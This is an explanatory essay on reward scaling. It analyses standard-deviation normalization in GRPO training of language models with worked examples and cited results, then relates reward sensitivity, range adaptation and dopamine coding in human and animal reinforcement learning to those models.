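Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, defend dividing by the standard deviation. Curvature limits how long a gradient step can safely be, and they proved that a prompt's curvature is at most a constant times its reward variance, $p(1-p)$. The proof assumes right-or-wrong rewards, one correct answer per prompt and a policy that computes its logits as weighted sums of features. Where the model almost always succeeds or almost always fails, the success rate changes slowly and nearly in a straight line, so a longer step is safe.

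In the choice between A and B with $c = 1$, the curvature with respect to the logit is $p(1-p)(1-2p)$. It rises from 0.01 at $p = 0.01$ to a peak of 0.096 near $p = 0.21$, which fits the argument. But it is zero at $p = 0.5$, where the variance is largest, so the variance is a rough guide to the curvature. Ge and colleagues found a correlation of 0.41 in a language model between the variance and an estimate of the curvature at the same point in training.

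They then compared guarantees on how fast the gradient shrinks toward zero, with and without the division. Each guarantee is an upper limit, and the division multiplies it by 2.5 times the average $\sigma$ over all prompts and steps. The division therefore improves the guarantee when that average is below 0.4, and in their smaller runs it was well below this. The proof assumes that training on one prompt doesn't interfere with another. Their measurements supported this early in training, but the prompts' gradients overlapped more later. A better upper limit also doesn't ensure a better result.

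The experiments compared three learners: one that divided by each prompt's standard deviation, one that divided by a single standard deviation for the whole batch, and one that didn't divide. The whole-batch version is a useful control because it cancels $c$ but leaves the relative weights of the prompts alone. The table shows final accuracy for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, averaged over three runs:

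| Division | GSM8K, easy problems | GSM8K, hard problems | MATH, level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per prompt | 97.2% | 87.1% | 58.3% |
| Whole batch | 96.1% | 85.3% | 55.7% |
| None | 95.1% | 84.2% | 54.1% |

The standard deviations between runs were 0.4 to 1.5 points. All three learners used the learning rate that worked best without the division, so the comparison didn't favor dividing. For the first 100 steps, the three did equally well. A gap then opened as success rates on different prompts spread out. It reached about 7 points on the hard problems by step 300 and narrowed toward the end.

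With a 7-billion-parameter model, the benefit of per-prompt division disappeared in one setting. The model could already solve 68% of its training problems, and late in training its accuracy on them was 85.9% with per-prompt division, 85.4% with whole-batch division and 86.1% with no division. In a second setting with harder problems, per-prompt division ended about 6 points ahead of no division on a held-out competition test, but each method was run only once. An earlier abstract of *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* reported that normalization consistently improved stability and convergence. In the 2026 version, Ge and colleagues limit the benefit to periods when the prompts still producing updates differ in difficulty.

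With groups of eight, the factor $1/\sigma$ lies between 2.0 and 3.0, so it can weight one prompt at most 1.5 times as heavily as another. Adam cancels most of the scaling that the prompts share.

The best learner in the first 7-billion-parameter setting scored 87.1%. It divided by $\sigma$, but it also picked prompts with probability proportional to an estimate of $\sigma$, which canceled the division's effect on the weights. A prompt with twice the standard deviation came up twice as often and got half the weight each time, so in theory the average update pointed in the same direction as with no division. The learner also stopped wasting samples on prompts it had already solved, and Ge and colleagues attribute its lead to this. Its success is compatible with Liu and colleagues' view that all prompts should keep the weight they have without the division.

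If a model can solve every prompt and there is no KL penalty, both weightings have the same optimum, and the dispute is only about which prompts the model should improve on first. The choice can affect the final policy when training stops early, when improving on some prompts lowers accuracy on others, or when a KL penalty limits how far the model can move from the reference policy. Experiments so far don't favor either weighting across tasks and models.

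### Rewards with more than two values

For right-or-wrong rewards, the division changes the length of a single prompt's average gradient but not its direction, as Yang, Du and colleagues (2026) proved in *GradAlign*. They also gave a counterexample for other rewards. Three actions pay 0, 1 and 3, and the policy picks each with probability 1/3. The average reward is 4/3, so the gradient with respect to the three logits is

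$$\frac{1}{3}\left(0 - \frac{4}{3},\; 1 - \frac{4}{3},\; 3 - \frac{4}{3}\right) = \frac{1}{9}(-4,\,-1,\,5).$$

The middle action pays less than average, so its logit should fall.

Now let the learner use groups of two. If the two rewards differ, each lies half the gap from their mean, and the standard deviation is also half the gap. The better action therefore gets an advantage of $+1$ and the worse one $-1$, whether the rewards were 0 and 1 or 0 and 3. Each pair of different actions comes up with probability 2/9, and averaging over the pairs gives

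$$\frac{1}{9}(-2,\,0,\,2).$$

The middle action beats the worst and loses to the best equally often, so the normalized gradient leaves its logit unchanged. The true and normalized gradients are about 11 degrees apart. If the best action had a reward of 100 instead of 3, the normalized gradient would stay the same but the true gradient would change direction, increasing the angle between them to about 30 degrees.

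When rewards are random, the same effect can make a learner choose the action with the lower average reward. Suppose one action always gives a reward of 4, and another gives 12 with probability 40% and 0 otherwise, for an average of 4.8. In groups of two, the first action gets the higher reward in 60% of its comparisons with the second. Dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the difference, so the learner ends up always choosing the first action.

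Both distortions arise because $\sigma$ depends on which answers are in the group. In very large groups $\sigma$ hardly varies from one group to the next, so the average gradient for a prompt returns to the direction it would have without dividing by $\sigma$. Many rewards used in practice have more than two values, for example when a model earns points for correct formatting as well as for a correct answer.

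### Small and empty signals

Dividing by $\sigma$ can turn a tiny difference in reward into a full-sized update. *Phase-Conditioned Reward Shaping for Token-Efficient LLM Reasoning* (Chen, Zhou and Hu, 2026) trained a model to solve math problems with less text. A correct answer earned about 1 point, minus a small penalty for length. The paper made this penalty up to 10% weaker or stronger depending on the kind of reasoning in each passage, which changed raw rewards by at most about 0.01.

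If four correct answers each have a reward of 1.05 and one is raised to 1.06, that answer gets an advantage of 1.5 and the others get $-0.5$, with the version of the standard deviation that Chen and colleagues used. A group with one right and three wrong answers gets the same advantages. Multiplying that group's rewards by 0.01 and adding 1.05 gives the rewards in this example, and the normalization cancels both changes. Their $\epsilon$ of $10^{-6}$ is far too small to matter. If one of the four answers were wrong, $\sigma$ would be about 0.5, and a change of 0.01 in a reward would barely change the advantages.

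The adjusted penalties shortened the answers by 3.13%, from 7,188 to 6,963 tokens on average. The success rate of a single attempt stayed at 62.07%, and the share of problems with at least one correct answer in 16 attempts rose from 86.08% to 87.67%. Chen and colleagues didn't repeat the training without dividing by the standard deviation, so how much of the effect came from the division is unknown. They also filtered out some groups during training, which may have removed many of the cases where the division matters most.

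Dividing by the standard deviation also normalizes rewards that carry no information. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) rewarded answers to arithmetic problems by coin flip, in groups of four. If the flips give rewards of 1, 0, 1 and 0, the advantages are 1, −1, 1 and −1, the same as if the first and third answers had been rewarded for being right. On average, all four flips agree in one group out of eight, and the advantages in the remaining groups have a mean square of 1. If the flips gave rewards of 0.001 and 0 instead, the updates would be the same.

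These updates average to zero because swapping the zeros and ones reverses every advantage, and both arrangements are equally likely. But each update still moves the parameters, and over 500 steps the movements can add up to a large change. Mao and colleagues did eight runs for each of 12 checkpoints from the later training of OLMo-2, a 7-billion-parameter language model. The average change in accuracy ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8. In the best case, the model started at 13.5%, and four of the eight runs finished between 59% and 77.5%. Mao and colleagues interpret the gains as a sign that the model already had the ability but rarely used it.

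Such drift can happen without the division. Undivided coin-flip rewards of 0 and 1 give advantages about half as large, and Adam would make up most of the difference. But Adam rescales the combined gradient of a batch, so when some prompts have informative rewards and others only noise, it can't scale up the noisy prompts' gradients separately. Without the division, noise of a thousandth of a point would hardly count next to real successes and failures, whereas dividing gives the noisy prompts advantages as large as the others. A larger $\epsilon$, such as 0.1, would suppress the noise, but $\epsilon$ would then have to grow in proportion to $c$.

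## Reward magnitude in human and animal choice

Psychologists also use reinforcement learning to describe how people and animals choose. Their standard model, which applies a softmax to a table of learned values, has the same ambiguity about units as the learners in earlier sections.

### Weak rewards or noisy choices

Suppose a person chooses repeatedly between A and B. After each choice, the estimate for the chosen option moves toward the payoff $r$:

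$$Q \leftarrow Q + \eta\,(\rho\,r - Q).$$

Here $\rho$ is the person's reward sensitivity, or how much one unit of payoff counts to them. The person then picks A or B by a softmax over the estimates $Q_A$ and $Q_B$. Psychologists usually write the softmax with the inverse temperature, $1/\alpha$.

Reward sensitivity $\rho$ works like the multiplier $c$, so if the estimates start at zero, the choices depend only on the ratio $\rho/\alpha$. Someone who often picks the worse option may care little about the payoff or may choose noisily, and both explanations fit the choices equally well. *Mapping anhedonia onto reinforcement learning* (Huys, Pizzagalli and colleagues, 2013) warns that insensitivity to reward can therefore look like too much exploration.

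Larger payoffs don't help, because they multiply the product by the same factor for everyone. An experimenter could instead ask how much effort a person will make for a reward. The person's indifference point doesn't depend on $\alpha$, but it gives only the ratio between sensitivity to reward and dislike of effort.

### Learning rate and sensitivity in anhedonia

The learning rate is easier to separate from sensitivity. Sensitivity determines where an estimate levels off, and the learning rate determines how fast it gets there. The table shows the average estimate for an option that pays 1 unit on 75% of tries:

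| Tries | $\rho = 4$, $\eta = 0.05$ | $\rho = 2$, $\eta = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 10 | 1.20 | 0.98 |
| 50 | 2.77 | 1.49 |

The two people start out alike because $\rho\eta$ is the same for both. An experiment has to run long enough for their estimates to diverge.

Huys and colleagues used this difference to study anhedonia, a reduced ability to feel pleasure and a main symptom of depression. They reanalyzed 392 sessions from six experiments with 313 people. In each trial, a mouth flashed on a cartoon face for a tenth of a second, and the person said whether it was long or short. Correct answers earned money 75% of the time for one length and 30% for the other, so a person who was unsure earned more by guessing the length that was rewarded more often. The model had a separate term for following the instructions, so that people who had trouble telling the mouths apart would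 not look insensitive to reward.

Huys and colleagues found that, among the 255 people with complete questionnaires, those who reported more anhedonia had lower reward sensitivity. They found no relationship between anhedonia and learning rate. A difference in sensitivity also explained the contrast between 23 depressed patients and 25 controls much better than a difference in learning rate did. A low dose of pramipexole, a drug that acts on dopamine receptors, affected learning rate more than reward sensitivity, but only one experiment, with 24 people, tested it.

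The separation between sensitivity and learning rate was incomplete. Their estimates had a correlation of −0.41, partly because a change in one can make up for a change in the other. The group comparisons also gave no strong evidence that either parameter differed between any two groups. They mainly indicate which parameter is more likely to differ, if either does.

Later results are mixed. In *Reinforcement Learning Disruptions in Individuals With Depression and Sensitivity to Symptom Change* (2021), depressed people with more anhedonia had lower learning rates and *higher* sensitivity to outcomes. These two changes partly cancel early in learning, so a trade-off between the estimates could have contributed to this result. *Anhedonia and Anxious Arousal Are Associated With Distinct Expectations About the Statistics* (2026) links anhedonia to a lower initial expectation that the environment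 will change. *Anhedonic Traits Do Not Impair Performance in a 3-Arm Bandit Task* (2026) reports that people with more anhedonic traits did not perform worse.

$\rho$ measures how strongly past payoffs influence later choices, which Huys and colleagues place closer to wanting than to liking. A low $\rho$ therefore doesn't show that rewards feel less pleasant. They cite several studies in which anhedonia scores didn't predict how pleasant people found sugar water, and another in which depressed people reacted more positively to good events in daily life than other people did. Because $\rho$ and $1/\alpha$ are interchangeable in this task, the low values could also reflect noisier choices.

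### Dopamine neurons and the range on offer

Midbrain dopamine neurons respond much like a TD error, firing more when a reward is better than predicted and less when it is worse. In *Adaptive Coding of Reward Value by Dopamine Neurons*, Tobler, Fiorillo and Schultz (2005) tested whether the response also grows with the size of the error. They showed monkeys pictures that each predicted two equally likely outcomes. The outcomes were 0 or 0.05 ml of juice for one picture, 0 or 0.15 ml for another, and 0 or 0.5 ml for a third.

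The neurons responded about equally to all three volumes of juice, although the largest was ten times the smallest. They had not reached their maximum response, since they responded more to larger volumes when no picture predicted the juice. Dividing the prediction error by the standard deviation of the predicted outcomes would produce similar responses to all three volumes. With equal chances of 0 and $x$, the error is $\pm x/2$ and the standard deviation is $x/2$, so the ratio is $\pm 1$ for every $x$.

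The response also depended on the other possible outcome. In another test, 0.15 ml of juice increased firing when the alternative was 0.05 ml and decreased it when the alternative was 0.5 ml.

However, the brain also responds to absolute reward size. The pictures themselves caused a stronger response when they predicted more juice on average. *Region-specific weighting of sensory intensity and reward prediction error by dopamine signals* (2026) reports that larger unannounced drops of water released more dopamine in mice, in all four brain regions measured.

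People seem to adjust in a similar way. *Dopamine Modulates Adaptive Prediction Error Coding in the Human Midbrain and Striatum* (2017) describes earlier work in which people had higher learning rates when rewards varied less. A learner that divides its errors by their usual size would show the same pattern.

### Range adaptation in people

In *Reference-point centering and range-adaptation enhance human reinforcement learning* (2018), Bavard, Lebreton and colleagues had 60 people learn about four fixed pairs of symbols. In one pair, the better symbol won €1 on 75% of tries and the worse one on 25%. A second pair had the same odds but paid 10 cents. The other two pairs involved losses, €1 in one and 10 cents in the other, and the better symbol lost less often.

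A softmax learner with a fixed temperature should do much worse with the small amounts. If it has learned the correct values and picks the better €1 symbol 85% of the time, it picks the better 10-cent symbol only 54% of the time. The actual difference in accuracy between large and small amounts averaged 10 percentage points in one experiment and 5 in the other. In *The functional form of value normalization in human reinforcement learning*, Bavard and Palminteri (2023) found no significant difference in accuracy between wide and narrow ranges of rewards among 50 people.

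Range adaptation could explain this. The learner rescales each outcome by the smallest and largest outcomes in its context:

$$r' = \frac{r - r_{\min}}{r_{\max} - r_{\min}}.$$

The formula converts winning €1, winning 10 cents and avoiding a loss all to 1. The last counts as 1 because 0 is the best outcome when the alternative is losing money. The formula therefore removes both a multiplier and an offset from the rewards.

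Bavard and colleagues found that people adapted only partly. The best model used a weighted average of the rescaled and original outcomes, with a mean weight of 0.5 on the rescaled ones. At that weight, €1 counts as 1 and 10 cents as 0.55, so a tenfold difference in money becomes less than a twofold difference in value. The weight was higher in the experiment that sometimes showed people what the other symbol would have paid.

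### Automatic control of exploration

If a learner knows the range $w = r_{\max} - r_{\min}$, rescaling the outcomes divides the gap between two values by $w$. The softmax then depends on

$$\frac{Q_A - Q_B}{w\,\alpha},$$

so range adaptation has the same effect as multiplying the temperature by the range. If every payoff grows by a factor of $c$, so does $w$, and the choices stay the same. This is the exact compensation for a softmax chooser, and the learner makes it without knowing $c$.

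*Achieving Scale-Invariant Reinforcement Learning Performance with Reward Range Normalization* tests this idea in simulated learners. The ordinary learner was accurate only at certain reward sizes, while the range-adapted learner was about equally accurate at every size. L'Hôtellier (2024), the study's first author, explains that the ordinary learner explored too much when rewards were small and too little when they were large. Changing its temperature only moved the reward size at which it did best. The study concludes that range adaptation automatically keeps exploration close to the best level.

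The temperature still matters, but one value can now suit every scale. With average payoffs of $0.75c$ and $0.25c$, outcomes between 0 and $c$, and $\alpha = 0.1$, the learners pick the better option this often once they know the values:

| $c$ | Ordinary learner | Range-adapted learner |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 51% | 99.3% |
| 1 | 99.3% | 99.3% |
| 100 | Practically always | 99.3% |

The range can differ from the gap that matters for a choice. If $c = 1$, a single jackpot of 100 raises the range to 100 and lowers the learner's accuracy to 51%. The study's more elaborate version, which keeps updating the limits of the range, also outperformed the ordinary learner in tasks with noisy or changing rewards.

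Reward size may also affect how much animals explore, but a model can explain the same behavior through changes in the learning rate. *Regulation of reinforcement learning parameters captures long‐term changes in rat behaviour* followed 24 rats for 24 days as they learned which of three levers gave rewards. A model captured how their behavior changed when the average reward rate controlled either the learning rate or the inverse temperature.

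### The cost of a relative scale

A learner that stores rescaled values can make mistakes when it compares options from different contexts. After the learning phase, Bavard and colleagues offered people every possible pair of symbols. The table shows four of the eight symbols, the values they should have if the learner gives equal weight to rescaled and original outcomes, and how often people chose them across all pairs:

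| Symbol | Average payoff | Learned value | Chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins 10 cents, 75% of tries | 7.5 cents | 0.41 | 71% |
| Wins €1, 25% of tries | 25 cents | 0.25 | 41% |
| Loses 10 cents, 25% of tries | −2.5 cents | 0.36 | 56% |
| Wins 10 cents, 25% of tries | 2.5 cents | 0.14 | 42% |

People chose the symbol worth 7.5 cents more often than the one worth 25 cents, and chose a symbol that lost money on average more often than one that made money. They also preferred the worse symbol when choosing directly between the two in each pair. People who relied more on rescaled outcomes did better with small amounts during learning but made more mistakes afterward.

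If €1 felt less than ten times as good as 10 cents, that would explain the learning phase equally well, but not why a symbol that loses money looked better than one that wins it.

Wagner, Wolf and Kiebel (2025) offer another explanation in *Action repetition biases choice in context-dependent decision-making*: people tend to repeat choices they have made often. In one of their tasks, people learned about one pair of options that paid off 70% and 50% of the time, and another pair that paid off 70% and 20% of the time. When the two 70% options later appeared together, 73% of people preferred the one from the easier 70/20 pair, which they had chosen more often. Every win was worth the same amount, so range adaptation predicts no preference.

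In a similar task, Wagner and colleagues showed the harder pair 50 times and the easier pair 30 times, and only 29% of participants preferred the option from the easier pair. The extra trials may also have given people a more accurate estimate, but 30 trials with feedback on both options should be enough for most learners. Across their own data and six older datasets, including those of Bavard and colleagues, a model with ordinary learning and repetition fitted better than the normalization models they tested.

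Molinaro and Collins (2023), in *Intrinsic rewards explain context-sensitive valuation in reinforcement learning*, propose that people also reward themselves for reaching a goal, such as getting the best available outcome. Their model explained the data at least as well as range adaptation. The mistakes are well established, but range adaptation may not be their main cause.

### Gradients of wellbeing

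The philosopher David Pearce has proposed using biotechnology to replace suffering with gradients of wellbeing. Bad events would then still feel less good than good ones, but they wouldn't feel bad. None of these experiments tested the proposal, so what follows is an inference from the models.

In the softmax model, choice probabilities at a given temperature depend only on the differences between values. Values of −5 and 5 give the same probabilities as 90 and 100, so choosing well doesn't require any value to be negative. Adding the same constant to every reward can still change which policy is best when behavior affects how long an episode lasts.

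The size of the gaps between the options' values matters more. To pick the worse of two options at most 1% of the time, a chooser needs a gap of at least $4.6\alpha$, and for one mistake in a million it needs $13.8\alpha$. If all gaps shrink tenfold while $\alpha$ stays the same, a 1% error rate becomes 39%. Smaller gaps also make learning harder, because the number of experiences needed to tell two averages apart grows with the square of the noise-to-gap ratio. With the same noise, a gap ten times smaller requires about a hundred times as many experiences.

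These disadvantages disappear if the noise shrinks along with the gaps, or if the gradients shift upward without narrowing. Range adaptation might let a brain use narrow gradients efficiently within a context, but it could also make a minor benefit in one context seem as important as a major one in another.

Moving all payoffs above zero might not remove suffering. A learner with only positive payoffs still needs negative prediction errors to correct estimates that are too high. In Tobler and colleagues' experiment, a welcome drink of juice reduced dopamine neurons' firing when a larger one had been possible. If such errors feel bad in themselves, some suffering could remain. Choices and firing rates can't settle whether they do, because the models contain no variable for how anything feels.
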